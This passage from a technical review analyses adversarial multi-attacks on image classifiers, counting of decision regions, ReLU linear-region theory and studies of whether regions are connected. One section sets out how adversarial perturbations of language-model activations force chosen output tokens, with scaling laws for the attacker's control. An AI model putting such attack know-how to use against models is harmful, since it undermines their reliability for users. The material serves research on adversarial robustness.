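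This limit doesn't depend on the linear approximation, but it is loose because L describes the worst case over all inputs and may be very large in a deep network. The argument also assigns each target a single point in feature space, although many features could produce the same output. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as qualitative, and it gives no figure for how similar two images have to be before an attack fails.

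### Evidence from inside the models

Li and colleagues looked for the shift and the deflection in Llava, a multimodal model with about 7 billion parameters. They made one perturbation for five ImageNet categories, each with its own target output, and compared image features from the model's second-to-last layer. The features of perturbed images lay far from those of unperturbed images and formed a separate cluster for each category. When they added the perturbation to an all-black image, whose pixel values are all zero, its features fell in the centre of the perturbed group.

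The result for the black picture is the most informative. Any successful attack would produce clusters by category near the output, because the categories have to produce different outputs. But if the perturbation had only carried each picture across its own local boundary, there would be no reason to expect a black picture to land in the middle of those clusters.

The pattern also held in two other models, Qwen and InternVL, and for two to nine categories. Features within a category's cluster had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95, while the similarity between perturbed and unperturbed pictures was strongly negative. The negative values are weaker evidence than they look because Li and colleagues first simplified the features with principal component analysis. This method normally subtracts the overall average, which alone puts two separate groups on opposite sides of zero.

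The evidence for the linear formula for the deflection is weaker. Li and colleagues started from the perturbation alone, added a picture at increasing strength, and compared the true features with those the formula predicted. At strength 1, the relative error was 3% for InternVL, 20% for Llava and 49% for Qwen. But the loss didn't drop substantially until strength 50 for Llava and Qwen and 200 for InternVL, and by then the errors were 91%, 85% and 76%. The formula therefore describes the models poorly at the point where the attack takes effect. The checks support a large shared shift followed by separation according to the picture, but the separation doesn't follow the linear formula.

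### Results on new pictures

Because Li and colleagues give each category its own target, they could measure success on pictures that the optimiser had not used. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) had earlier moved pictures from several chosen classes into a single "sink" class. Li and colleagues count a success only if the model's output matches the target text exactly. The perturbation is a six-pixel-wide frame around the picture, so it affects few pixels but can change them a lot.

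With two targets, one frame succeeded on 93% of new pictures on Qwen. The rate was 77% with three targets, 61% with four, 66% with five and 31% with nine. The small rise from four to five is probably noise, because there were only about 20 test pictures per category.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited number of mappings that a perturbation with few pixels can store. The frame covers 7,056 pixels. When they used four corner patches totaling 1,600 pixels, success on Llava and Qwen fell to zero at eight targets. Enlarging the patches from 20 to 40 pixels on a side raised success to 51% and 58%. Zheng and colleagues found a similar but milder effect in reprogramming. In one case, enlarging the frame from 64 to 224 pixels on a side raised accuracy on digits from 70.6% to 90.6%.

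The number of pixels can't fully explain the results. With six targets on InternVL, the corner patches succeeded on 93% of new pictures, while the much larger frame succeeded on only 64%. The optimiser also matters. With five targets on Qwen, the frame's success rate fell from 66% to zero when Li and colleagues removed one component of their method. A rate of zero may therefore mean that no suitable perturbation exists, or only that the optimiser failed to find one.

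They also tested near-identical pictures, using frames from the same video. Success averaged 72% for robot scenes with two targets and 62% for driving scenes with five. With two targets, every model had reached at least 88% on ImageNet photographs. The drop fits the idea that similar inputs are harder to separate, but these perturbations were also trained on far less data, with five frames per category instead of 50 photographs. On Llava with two targets, cutting the number of ImageNet training photographs from 50 to 10 was enough to lower success on new pictures from 95% to 10%, while success on the training pictures was 100%.

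### Noisy copies of one picture

Fort's experiment with noisy copies tests both accounts while controlling how similar the inputs are. Fort made 64 copies of one picture, added different random noise to each, assigned each a random target, and ran the optimiser for 20 steps. Fort then divided the number of successful attacks by the number for 64 different pictures. With very little noise, the copies could not be sent to different targets. The ratio rose with the noise, and at a standard deviation of about 0.3 the copies were as easy to attack as different pictures.

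That is a lot of noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two such copies are about 0.3 × √(2D) apart, ignoring clipping. For D = 3,072 dimensions this is 23.5, about the same as the typical distance between two random points in the input cube. By the time the copies act as separate pictures, the network's probability for the original class has also fallen to almost zero, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker can independently steer many points close to an ordinary picture.

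Both accounts predict the general trend. In the half-space model, nearly identical copies have nearly identical gradients, so sending one copy to class a and another to class b requires almost opposite movements along almost the same direction. If the gradients differ by an angle θ and both copies are at distance t from the boundary between a and b, on the wrong sides of it, the shortest perturbation has length t / sin(θ/2). This is 115t when θ is 1 degree, 11.5t at 10 degrees and 1.41t at 90 degrees. In Li and colleagues' account, more noise puts the inputs further apart, so the encoder has to stretch the distance between them less, only a tenth as much when there is ten times the noise.

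Neither account predicts the figure of 0.3. The half-space model could if someone measured how quickly the gradients of noisy copies diverge, but the bound can't because L is unknown. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) similarly compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy, and describes a training method that keeps the two aligned. If the gradients in Fort's network were nearly perpendicular at a noise level of, say, 0.05, the half-space model would wrongly predict that the copies separate there. The model also implies that networks trained to keep these gradients aligned should need more noise before the copies separate.

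The network's overall response may matter more than the gradients. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a photograph. VGG19's logits before and after had a correlation of 0.91, so the network still responded to both versions similarly. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from a single photograph and a different network.

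### Where the two accounts disagree

The clearest difference is in how P affects pictures that the optimiser never used. Suppose a hundred pictures have perpendicular gradients and equal thresholds t, so that P has length 10t. A new picture whose gradient points in an unrelated direction moves only about 10t/√D towards its boundary. In 150,528 dimensions this is less than 3% of the way, so the picture should keep its label. If P instead causes a large shift shared by all pictures, the new picture's features shift too, and it should usually lose its label even if nobody chose a target for it. This would be easy to test on Fort's perturbations.

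In a related test on VGG19, Zhang and colleagues compared the logits of a perturbed picture with those of the picture alone and of the perturbation alone. With a targeted universal perturbation, the perturbed picture's logits followed those of the perturbation and had close to zero correlation with those of the original picture. With a perturbation made for one picture, they were influenced more by the picture. On this test, a multi-attack should resemble the universal perturbation if it is a shared shift, or the perturbation made for one picture if it is a collection of local crossings.

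The accounts also differ on how much longer the perturbation must be as pictures are added. If the gradients are perpendicular and the thresholds are equal, the shortest perturbation for 64 pictures is eight times as long as for one. A shared shift would need a long perturbation even for a few pictures, but adding more might lengthen it only slightly. Testing this requires finding the shortest perturbation for each number of pictures.

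On present evidence, the shared shift better describes Li and colleagues' frames, which work on new pictures and move even a black picture into the same part of feature space. It is unclear whether it also describes Fort's multi-attacks. Their size makes a large shift plausible, but Fort gave each picture its own random target, so the optimiser had no category to learn. The closest comparison in Li and colleagues' work is the perturbation made from only 10 photographs, which succeeded on every training picture and almost no new ones. That result doesn't settle the question, because a new picture can miss its target and still have moved a long way with the others.

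## Estimating how many regions surround an image

Fort estimates how many regions surround a single image from the size of the largest fully successful batch. The estimate rests on a short probability argument, which Fort calls a toy theory.

Suppose N cells lie within some distance of each picture, and in each cell the network is confident of one class. The cells around different pictures are in different places. Now draw a random perturbation v that carries every picture into some cell. If the network has C classes and all are equally common, the first picture lands in a cell of its target class with probability 1/C. The same goes for the second picture, and if the two are independent, both land in their target classes with probability 1/C². For n pictures,

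probability that v gives every picture its target = (1/C)^n

Fort treats the N cells as N tries, so the expected number of successes is N × (1/C)^n. A multi-attack should exist when this number is at least 1, which means that N has to be at least C^n. The largest batch an attacker can handle is then

n_max ≈ log N / log C

An experiment measures n_max, and solving for N gives N ≈ C^n_max. With 1,000 classes, N is about 1,000^160, or 10^480, for 160 pictures and 10^300 for 100 pictures. Fort's published figure of 10^O(100) covers both. With ten classes and 100 pictures, N is about 10^100. Fort describes the difference from the 1,000-class case as small, which is fair for the exponents, but the numbers themselves differ by a factor of 10^200.

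The estimate sets no maximum distance between the image and the N cells. Fort's perturbations were well above the usual limit of 8/255, so the cells are not all close to the image. They also don't have to be high-confidence regions, since Fort counts a success whenever the target class has the largest logit.

### Testing the assumptions

The argument assumes that all classes are equally common, that the images respond independently, that the optimiser finds a multi-attack whenever one exists, and that the number of tries equals the number of regions around one image.

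Some classes probably take up more cells than others, and correcting for this makes the estimate larger. Fort draws targets evenly from the 1,000 classes, so rare classes come up as often as common ones. Suppose half of the classes take up 90% of the cells. Each common class then has a probability of 0.0018 and each rare one 0.0002. For 160 pictures, half with common targets and half with rare ones, the exponent rises from 480 to about 515.

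Independence is plausible for different pictures, but Fort's noise experiment showed that it fails for nearly identical copies of one picture. If a perturbation tends to push all pictures towards the same class, their labels will agree more often than they would by chance. Most patterns of unrelated targets then become rarer, which again raises the estimate.

The optimiser may have missed perturbations that exist, so the true n_max could be above 160. But the formula can't be applied directly to the successes in larger batches, because an attacker who needs any 160 successes out of 1,024 pictures has about 10^191 possible sets of pictures to succeed on. Allowing for that choice lowers the exponent from 480 to about 289.

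None of these corrections brings N down to an ordinary number. The assumption about the number of tries is a much bigger problem. A perturbation puts picture A into one of A's cells and picture B into one of B's cells. If the cells around A and B are in unrelated places, two perturbations can put A into the same cell and B into different ones. These are two different tries, although A's cell is the same in both. The number of tries is therefore the number of combinations of cells, which can be as high as N^n. Putting N^n in place of N changes the condition to

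N^n / C^n ≥ 1, so N ≥ C

A thousand regions around each image, one per class, could be enough for a multi-target perturbation to exist. Fort assumes the images are independent when multiplying their probabilities, but not when counting the number of tries.

### A counterexample with two regions

The half-space model from the previous section shows how large the error can be. Each picture has one flat boundary and so only two regions near it, yet all 2^n label patterns can occur for n pictures. For 100 pictures and two classes, Fort's formula gives 2^100, or about 10^30, regions around each picture instead of two.

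The same thing can happen with 1,000 classes if each picture has 999 parallel boundaries instead of one. These cut its surroundings into 1,000 strips, one for each class, and the component of the perturbation along that picture's direction determines which strip the picture lands in. If the 160 directions are linearly independent, the attacker can choose all 160 components separately, so all 10^480 label patterns occur even though each picture has only 1,000 regions around it.

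To see what the formula does count, picture the space of all perturbations instead of the space of all images. Each picture's boundary appears there as a boundary between the perturbations that change its label and those that don't. With n pictures, n boundaries cut this space into cells, and all the perturbations in one cell produce the same label pattern. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the standard count for m flat boundaries in general position in D dimensions:

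number of cells = (m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose D)

When m is no larger than D, this equals 2^m. Three boundaries in a plane make only 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 cells, so for three two-pixel pictures at least one of the eight patterns cannot occur. Ten boundaries in a plane make 56 cells, against 1,024 possible patterns. In 3,072 dimensions, though, a hundred boundaries make all 2^100 cells. So C^n counts combinations across the whole batch, and the formula is wrong to use it as the count for each picture.

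The counterexample shows that a multi-attack is no evidence of many regions around an image, but it doesn't prove that real images have few. A successful attack does show that each picture can reach a region of its own target class, and other experiments extend this to several classes per picture. Han and colleagues' generator moved thousands of ImageNet pictures to ten random targets each, almost always successfully. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched random flat subspaces passing through CIFAR-10 training images. They could reach each of the ten classes using far fewer dimensions than the 3,072 of the full pixel space. These results are good evidence for at least one region per class near a typical image, whereas a count of 10^480 would require about 10^477 separate regions for the average ImageNet class.

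### What a large count around one image would require

Such a number is possible in principle, even for a fairly small network. Take a picture and 1,600 perpendicular directions, and write x_j for the distance moved in direction j. Let a made-up classifier label an input "cat" when

| |x_1| − 1 | + | |x_2| − 1 | + … + | |x_1600| − 1 | < 0.5

and "dog" otherwise. Every x_j in a cat input has to be near 1 or near −1, so there is a cat region for each combination of signs. To get from one cat region to another, some x_j has to pass through 0, where the label is "dog". The picture therefore has 2^1,600, or about 10^481, separate cat regions around it. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so 6,400 hidden units are enough. *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) has a more general result: if depth can grow too, the number of separate parts of a decision region can grow exponentially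 with the size of the network.

It would be hard to show that a trained network has anything like this structure. One could collect many inputs near a picture that all have the same label, and check which of them can be joined by a path along which the label doesn't change. If a million samples all fell into different regions of similar size, N would probably be at least about 10^11. Showing in this way that N is as large as 10^480 would take about 10^240 samples. Researchers would need to find a pattern that can be extrapolated, such as a long list of directions in which each combination of signs leads to a separate region, and then test a random selection of the combinations.

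Researchers have counted regions directly only on slices of input space. In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew straight lines between pairs of CIFAR-10 training images and counted the stretches where the predicted label stayed the same. For ResNet18, the average was 1.13 before training and 3.26 after 200 passes through the training data. Two random training images belong to different classes nine times out of ten, so a network that classifies them correctly must average at least 1.9 stretches. The trained networks averaged only about 1.4 more. Networks with higher counts also tended to have a larger gap between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.98.

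Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, instead counted patches on 500 planes, each passing through three training images of the same class. The count was very low before training. Among trained networks, it was highest for those just large enough to fit all their training data, and it was higher when 10% of the training images had random labels. This fits the explanation given earlier for Fort's result on shuffled labels.

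Neither study can rule out a huge N, because the cat regions in the example above are so small and so specifically placed that a line between two training images would almost never meet one. Slices can also make the count too high, because two patches that look separate on a plane may be connected outside it, a point Li, Xu and colleagues make about connectivity in subspaces. The tests in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* suggest that such connections are common. If every class had a single connected region, the whole input cube would hold only 1,000 regions.

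### Linear pieces are not decision regions

The theory of ReLU networks also produces enormous numbers, but they don't support Fort's. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, the logits are linear functions of the pixel values. The network therefore divides the input space into pieces and uses a single linear formula within each one.

A first-layer unit switches at a flat boundary, so the cell formula above gives the number of pieces for a network with one hidden layer. Deeper layers can multiply this number by folding the input space. For example, the function |x| folds a line in half, so every later layer receives the same value for x and −x. A later layer's boundary at |x| = 1 therefore appears in the input space at both x = 1 and x = −1. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, stack such folds to show how many pieces a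 deep network can have.

A network with two inputs and 24 units has at most 1 + 24 + 276 = 301 pieces if all the units are in one layer. If the units are in three layers of eight, each of the first two layers can fold the plane into 16 copies, and the last can cut each copy into 37 pieces, which gives 16 × 16 × 37 = 9,472 pieces. No arrangement of 24 units can have more than 2^24 pieces, or about 17 million, because each unit is either on or off.

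These maximums require carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, study typical numbers instead. They prove that with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a line is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth. Fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, started with close to one piece per unit. The number fell slightly early in training, then recovered and stayed near its initial value.

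They also show how fragile the large constructions can be. About 3n + 4 units can produce a zigzag with 2^n teeth, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights removes most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that the pieces in their own construction survive any sufficiently small change in the weights, so networks with that many pieces are not infinitely rare. The two results are compatible because the changes those pieces survive may be far smaller than 0.1.

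| Result | Weights | Number of linear pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Montúfar and colleagues, upper limit | Any | At most 2^U |
| Montúfar and colleagues, L layers of width w | Specially chosen | At least ⌊w/D⌋^(D(L−1)) × [(w choose 0) + … + (w choose D)] |
| Hanin and Rolnick, along a line | Random, average | Proportional to U |
| Hanin and Rolnick, whole space | Random, average | At most (T × U)^D / D! per unit of volume |

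Here U is the number of units, D the number of input dimensions, ⌊w/D⌋ is w/D rounded down, and T is a constant that depends on the network. The last bound applies when U is at least D and no two connections share a weight, so it does not cover convolutional networks such as ResNet50.

Hanin and Rolnick call the typical number of pieces surprisingly small compared with the maximum. On a two-dimensional slice, it is about U²/2. But with 3,072 dimensions, 10,000 units and T = 1, their bound allows about 10^2,900 pieces in the input cube, so it does not rule out 10^480 decision regions.

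A network can also have many linear pieces but few decision regions. Each piece with a fixed on-off pattern of units is convex, and the logits are linear on it, so each class takes up at most one connected part of it. The number of decision regions is therefore at most C times the number of such pieces, but it can be far lower. For example, one hidden layer of 1,600 units with boundaries in general position in 3,072 dimensions makes 2^1,600 (about 10^481) pieces, about as many as Fort's estimate of N. Suppose the network adds up the units' outputs and labels an input "cat" when the total is below some positive threshold and "dog" otherwise. The cat region is then convex and the dog region is everything outside it, so there are only two decision regions.

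In trained networks the two counts can rise or fall together. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) shows this with exact counts for a small network with two inputs. On an easy dataset, both the pieces and the decision regions became finer during training. When the network had to memorise random labels for 10,000 points, it failed to form a useful boundary and the number of pieces fell. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) counts the separate parts of decision boundaries in small untrained networks and finds many more that extend to infinity in deep networks than in shallow ones. No such count exists for a network that classifies photographs, so the work on ReLU networks does not establish N for ResNet50.

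### Counting bits instead of regions

C^n is still the number of label patterns an attacker could choose from. Its base-2 logarithm is the amount of output the attacker controls, in bits, which can be compared with the amount of input the attacker controls. This comparison does not depend on any assumption about how many regions surround an image.

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) made the comparison for language models, where both amounts are easy to vary. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of V entries. It first turns each token into a list of d numbers, called its activations. The attacker adds a perturbation to the activations of the first a tokens and tries to make the model continue the text with t particular tokens. There are V^t possible continuations of that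 length, so lengthening the target is like adding classes to a classifier.

This is already close to a multi-attack. The model produces one token at a time, so the perturbation has to work on a different input for each target token: the original text plus the target tokens so far. Fort also ran true multi-attacks, in which one perturbation had to make up to eight texts each continue with its own target. The texts and targets were random tokens, and Fort again optimised with Adam, usually for 300 steps.

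For each setting, Fort found t_max, the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%. The results fit the law

t_max = κ × f × a / n

where f is the fraction of the activation values that the attacker may change and n is the number of texts attacked at once. The constant κ, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate by controlling all the activations of one input token. For Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 128. By the law, an attacker with one token's activations can dictate 128 tokens for one text or 32 tokens for each of four texts. With half of the activation values, it is 64 tokens for one text. Fort tested 12 combinations of a, f and n on this model, and they fell close to a single line. Experiments that varied only a and n gave a κ of 119.

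To compare models, Fort defines the attack resistance χ as the number of input bits an attacker needs to control for each output bit:

χ = (d × p) / (κ × log2 V)

Here p is the number of bits used to store each activation value, which was 16. For Pythia-70M, d is 512, κ is 24.2 and log2 V is about 15.6, so χ = 8,192 / 378 = 21.7.

| Model | Parameters | Activation values per token, d | Attack multiplier, κ | Attack resistance, χ |
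|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

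Within the Pythia family, χ stays between 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows 40-fold. Fort takes this as evidence that the attacker's control depends on the relative sizes of the input and output spaces. The data fit this idea reasonably well but not exactly. From Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-2.8B, d rises by a quarter but κ falls. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B have the same d, but their multipliers range from 43 to 128, so something other than d also matters, perhaps training.

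The linear dependence on a, f and n within a single model is the stronger result. It also supports the idea of counting combinations, because attacking twice as many texts at once halves the target length for each, so the total controlled output stays the same.

Fort checked the idea on Pythia-70M with a very different attack that replaces input tokens instead of changing activations. The attack needed about eight input tokens for each output token, so χ was 8.3, compared with 21.7 for the activation attack. The two values differ by a factor of 2.6, which is fairly close given that a token carries about 16 bits and its activations carry 8,192.

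The absolute values of χ are less certain than the scaling. Fort notes that a model may not use all 16 bits of each activation value. If only eight mattered, every χ in the table would be half as large. The perturbations also had no size limit, so the law describes how much an attacker can control with a perturbation of any size, but does not explain why small perturbations work.

### The same calculation for images

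Fort did not publish this calculation for images, but it takes only a few steps. Choosing one of 1,000 labels for each of 160 pictures takes

160 × log2(1,000) ≈ 1,594 bits

of output. A 224 × 224 picture has 150,528 values, normally stored with 8 bits each, so the attacker controls

150,528 × 8 ≈ 1.2 million bits

of input. That is about 755 input bits per output bit, or 30 to 50 times the figure for the Pythia models. If the image attack had been as efficient as the attacks on Pythia, one perturbation could have given between 4,800 and 8,000 pictures their chosen labels.

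The choice of 8 bits is debatable, because the optimiser worked with more precise numbers than image files store. But the gap remains even if precision is left out of the comparison, since the image attack used about 94 pixel values per output bit, while the attacks on Pythia used between 0.9 and 1.6 activation values.

This doesn't mean that image classifiers are harder to control. Fort's 160 comes from a run of 200 steps in which the attack had to succeed on every picture, whereas t_max allows a 50% failure rate. Neighbouring pixels may also have similar effects on a classifier, in which case 150,528 values give the attacker far fewer independent ways to influence the output. Still, the calculation shows that a multi-attack on 160 pictures uses a small part of the control available in principle, so it doesn't require unusual geometry.

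### Dimension and resolution

The scaling law for language models fits poorly with Fort's resolution experiment. If the number of pictures an attacker can handle were proportional to the number of values under the attacker's control, raising the resolution from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 would multiply it by 49. If it were proportional to the logarithm of the resolution r, as Fort suggested from the graph, the increase would be

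log 224 / log 32 ≈ 1.56

C^n, Fort's estimate of N, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions if n is proportional to that number, but only as a power of r if n is proportional to log r.

Part of the conflict may come from the experiment's design. The batch held 1,024 pictures, so a 49-fold increase would have been possible only if no more than 20 had reached their targets at the lowest resolution. The two experiments also restrict the attacker differently, since Fort chose the usable activation values at random in the language models, while a lower resolution in the image experiment confines the attacker to coarse patterns. If the network responds more strongly to coarse patterns than to fine ones, the first few thousand values would produce most of the effect and the rest would add little, so the count would rise slowly.

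A fairer comparison would keep the resolution at 224 × 224, let the attacker change only a random fraction of the pixel values, and find the largest batch that succeeds completely for each fraction. If the batch size grew in proportion to the fraction, the linear law found in language models would hold for image classifiers too, and the slow growth with resolution would probably be due to the coarse patterns. If the batch size grew much more slowly than the fraction, the law would not hold for image classifiers.

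## Whether regions of the same class are connected

Two ship regions should be counted as one if a path of images classified as ships connects them. Fort counts all of the estimated 10^O(100) regions around an image as distinct, but a multi-attack can't show whether regions with the same label connect elsewhere. Several groups have looked for such paths directly.

### What "connected" means

A region is path-connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. Otherwise, it splits into connected components, which are its largest path-connected pieces. A set is "connected", a slightly weaker property, if no two disjoint open sets can divide it between them. The two properties agree for decision regions because the logits change continuously, which makes each region open once its boundary is excluded.

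A region is simply connected if it is path-connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. A flat ring is path-connected but not simply connected, because a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point. A solid ball with a bubble inside is simply connected, because a loop can move around the bubble as it shrinks, but a ball with a tunnel drilled through it is not, because a loop around the tunnel can't shrink to a point. In D dimensions, an obstacle has to extend in about D − 2 directions to stop a loop from shrinking. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* points out that high dimension alone doesn't rule out such obstacles.

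Whether a region is connected also depends on how far a path may go. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) call a region connected in K if the part of it inside K is connected, where K is a closed, bounded set such as a small ball around an image or the whole input cube. A region can be connected overall but in separate pieces inside K. For example, if a classifier labels a point (x, y) "cat" when |x| > 1 or y < −5, and "dog" otherwise, the cat region has two pieces within a distance of 2 from the origin, one on each side, and any path between them within the region must pass below y = −5.

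The same thing can happen to the made-up classifier from the previous section, which had about 10^481 separate cat regions in 1,600 directions around a picture. Suppose it also labels everything more than 50 units away in one further direction "cat". The original formula didn't involve that direction, so the old cat regions all extend along it without limit and now join into a single region. Within a distance of 45 from the picture, there are still about 10^481 separate pieces. So evidence that a class has one region overall is compatible, in principle, with Fort's count of the regions near one image.

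### Paths between images with the same label

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, searched for paths between images along which CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, assigns the same label. Their program draws a straight line between two images with the same label and checks the label at closely spaced points. If the label changes, the program uses the smallest perturbation it can find to move the line's midpoint into the region, then bends the path through the new point. It repeats this on each half until every point it checks has the right label.

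They tested three kinds of image pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs. In the second, one photograph showed something else, and the network gave it the same label as the other only because of a targeted perturbation. In the third, random noise with a targeted perturbation replaced that photograph. They found evidence of a path between the two images in every pair. The paths had ten bends on average, and results were similar for three other networks.

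This is strong evidence against large numbers of separate islands. If a class consisted of two equal-sized islands and the endpoints fell into them at random, about half of the searches would fail. With 10^477 islands per class, nearly all would fail. The search could miss islands that contain no photographs and that attacks never reach, but such islands wouldn't help explain multi-attacks.

The paths were also nearly straight, with an average length 0.01% greater than the direct distance. A path that short can't stray from the straight line by more than 0.7% of the distance between its ends. At 224 × 224 pixels, two random points of the cube are typically about 158 apart, so the path can stray by at most about 1.1, or about 0.7/255 per pixel value if the deviation is spread evenly.

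Small detours like these are targeted adversarial perturbations, so the search succeeds partly because such perturbations are easy to find. The part of the region that a path runs through may be extremely narrow. The regions are also not convex, since a random mixture of two images from the same region stayed in it only about 80% of the time, and mixtures of more images did so much less often. Fawzi and colleagues also note that checking points along a path, however closely spaced, does not formally prove that the label stays the same between them.

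Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, found connections between images of the same class without using perturbations. They trained a small network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers that summarise each picture instead of its pixels. They then drew a straight line between every pair of correctly classified ships in the test set. The label stayed "ship" all the way along 89% of the lines, and every remaining pair could be linked through other ships. Each ship was linked directly to at least 220 others.

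The results support a connected ship region with fairly wide passages, at least between real ships. They don't establish the paper's conclusion that the region is star-shaped, which would require one central point from which a straight line to any other point in the region stays inside it. With only two classes and 200 input dimensions, this is a much easier case than ImageNet.

### Filling loops

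A connected region might still have holes, with two paths between the same images passing on opposite sides of one. Swaminathan and Akgün tested for such holes in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They took four images with the same predicted label, joined them into a loop using the path search of Fawzi and colleagues, and tried to fill the loop with a surface on which every image keeps that label. If such a surface exists, the loop can shrink to a point along it.

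The program starts with a four-cornered patch made by blending the four images and checks the label at a grid of points on it. If any point has the wrong label, the program divides the patch into four smaller ones. If a new corner inside the loop has the wrong label, a small DeepFool-style correction moves it back into the region. The program repeats this for each patch until all the patch's grid points have the right label or the patch is so small that the program checks only its corners. A loop counts as unresolved if some patches meet neither condition after 14 rounds of division.

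On ImageNet, Swaminathan and Akgün tested one loop for each of the 1,000 classes in each of six networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The program filled all 6,000 loops. Depending on the network, between 6.5% and 41.5% of the loops needed no division, and none needed more than ten rounds. Each loop consists of four paths, so the study also extends the earlier path results to newer networks.

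The comparison with untrained networks used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. An untrained network gave the same label to all 10,000 test pictures, so there was only one region to test. To get more regions, Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each class's average logit before choosing the label. The program then filled 877 of 1,520 loops in the adjusted untrained networks, compared with all 2,000 in trained ones. On the initial patch, typically about 7% of the points had the right label in the untrained networks, compared with 82% in the trained ones.

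So training seems to make regions much smoother on this scale, but the adjustment also changes the regions, so training may not cause the whole difference. The other 643 loops may surround real holes or may just need more rounds of division.

A method that fills every loop is informative only if it can fail when there is a hole. To check this, Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial region in 3,072 dimensions. Two of the coordinates had to lie in a flat ring, and the other 3,070 could take any value. A loop around the ring can't be filled, and the program left it unresolved for holes with a radius of 0.5 grey levels or more. It missed holes with a radius of 0.25 or less and wrongly accepted the surface. (A distance of one grey level here means changing every pixel value by one step out of 255.)

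The program stops checking inside a patch once the patch size reaches half a grey level. For a 224 × 224 picture, this is an L2 distance of about 0.76, so the program could miss quite a lot. When Swaminathan and Akgün checked two of the finished surfaces at 8,450 points, six points had the wrong label, all inside patches this small. They also varied this limit from 1 grey level down to 0.125. For 112 loops filled at every setting, each halving more than tripled the average number of patches. The number would have roughly doubled each time if the label had gone wrong only along a few curves on the surface, so the difficult parts seem to cover a considerable area.

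The program also allows pixel values below 0 or above 255, which no image file can contain, so strictly the result concerns the space of all lists of numbers rather than the input cube. This is probably a minor problem. Blending valid pictures always gives a valid picture, so a surface can leave the cube only where the program has corrected a point. The largest correction in the three surfaces that Swaminathan and Akgün examined was about 0.05 grey levels.

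More importantly, a surface can go around an enclosed pocket of another class, just as a path can, so a region could contain a great many such pockets and still pass both tests. The tests would detect a pocket only if a path started inside it and failed to reach the rest of the pocket's class.

### Network width and disconnected regions

Some networks can't have disconnected regions at all. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that every decision region is connected if the network meets these conditions:

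- no hidden layer is wider than the input or than the layer before it
- the activation function is continuous, always increasing and able to produce any number
- every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, meaning that no unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights

Leaky ReLU qualifies because it multiplies negative numbers by a small positive factor, but ordinary ReLU doesn't, because it turns them all into zero.

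The proof works backwards from the output. Each class occupies a convex region in the last hidden layer's space, because only linear comparisons of logits remain. Going back through an activation function of this kind can bend the region but not split it. Going back through the weights can only tilt and stretch it, or extend it in directions that the layer ignores. The region is therefore still connected in input space.

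One extra unit is enough to disconnect the region. With a single input x and a leak factor of 0.1, two leaky ReLU units can compute leaky(x) + leaky(−x), which equals 0.9|x|. This exceeds 0.9 only when x > 1 or x < −1, so the region has two separate parts. One unit couldn't produce this gap, because its output either always rises or always falls as x increases.

Beise and colleagues have a weaker result that also covers ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every component of every region is unbounded. Any component that enters the input cube must therefore reach the cube's surface, but a region may still have several components. Their example is a network with two inputs in which a region has two separate parts inside a square.

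They also trained networks to separate an inner sphere from an outer one, a task that needs an enclosed region. In 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions, only networks wider than the input reached 100% accuracy. But networks much narrower than the input could fit all the training data for handwritten digits, letters and pictures of clothing, so the restriction has little practical effect there.

Neither theorem applies to the ResNet50 that Fort attacked, because its first layer is wider than its input, turning 150,528 values into 802,816. Its regions need not be connected, and if they are, the reason must be training or some other property of the network.

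Even where the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues applies, the connection can be far from any real image. For example, a network with two inputs, x and y, might label a point "cat" when leaky(x) + leaky(−x + 0.001y) is greater than 0.9. This network is no wider than its input and its weights have full rank, so the cat region must be connected. Near the origin, however, it looks like two separate regions, which join only at about y = 900, well outside the range of pixel values in any image.

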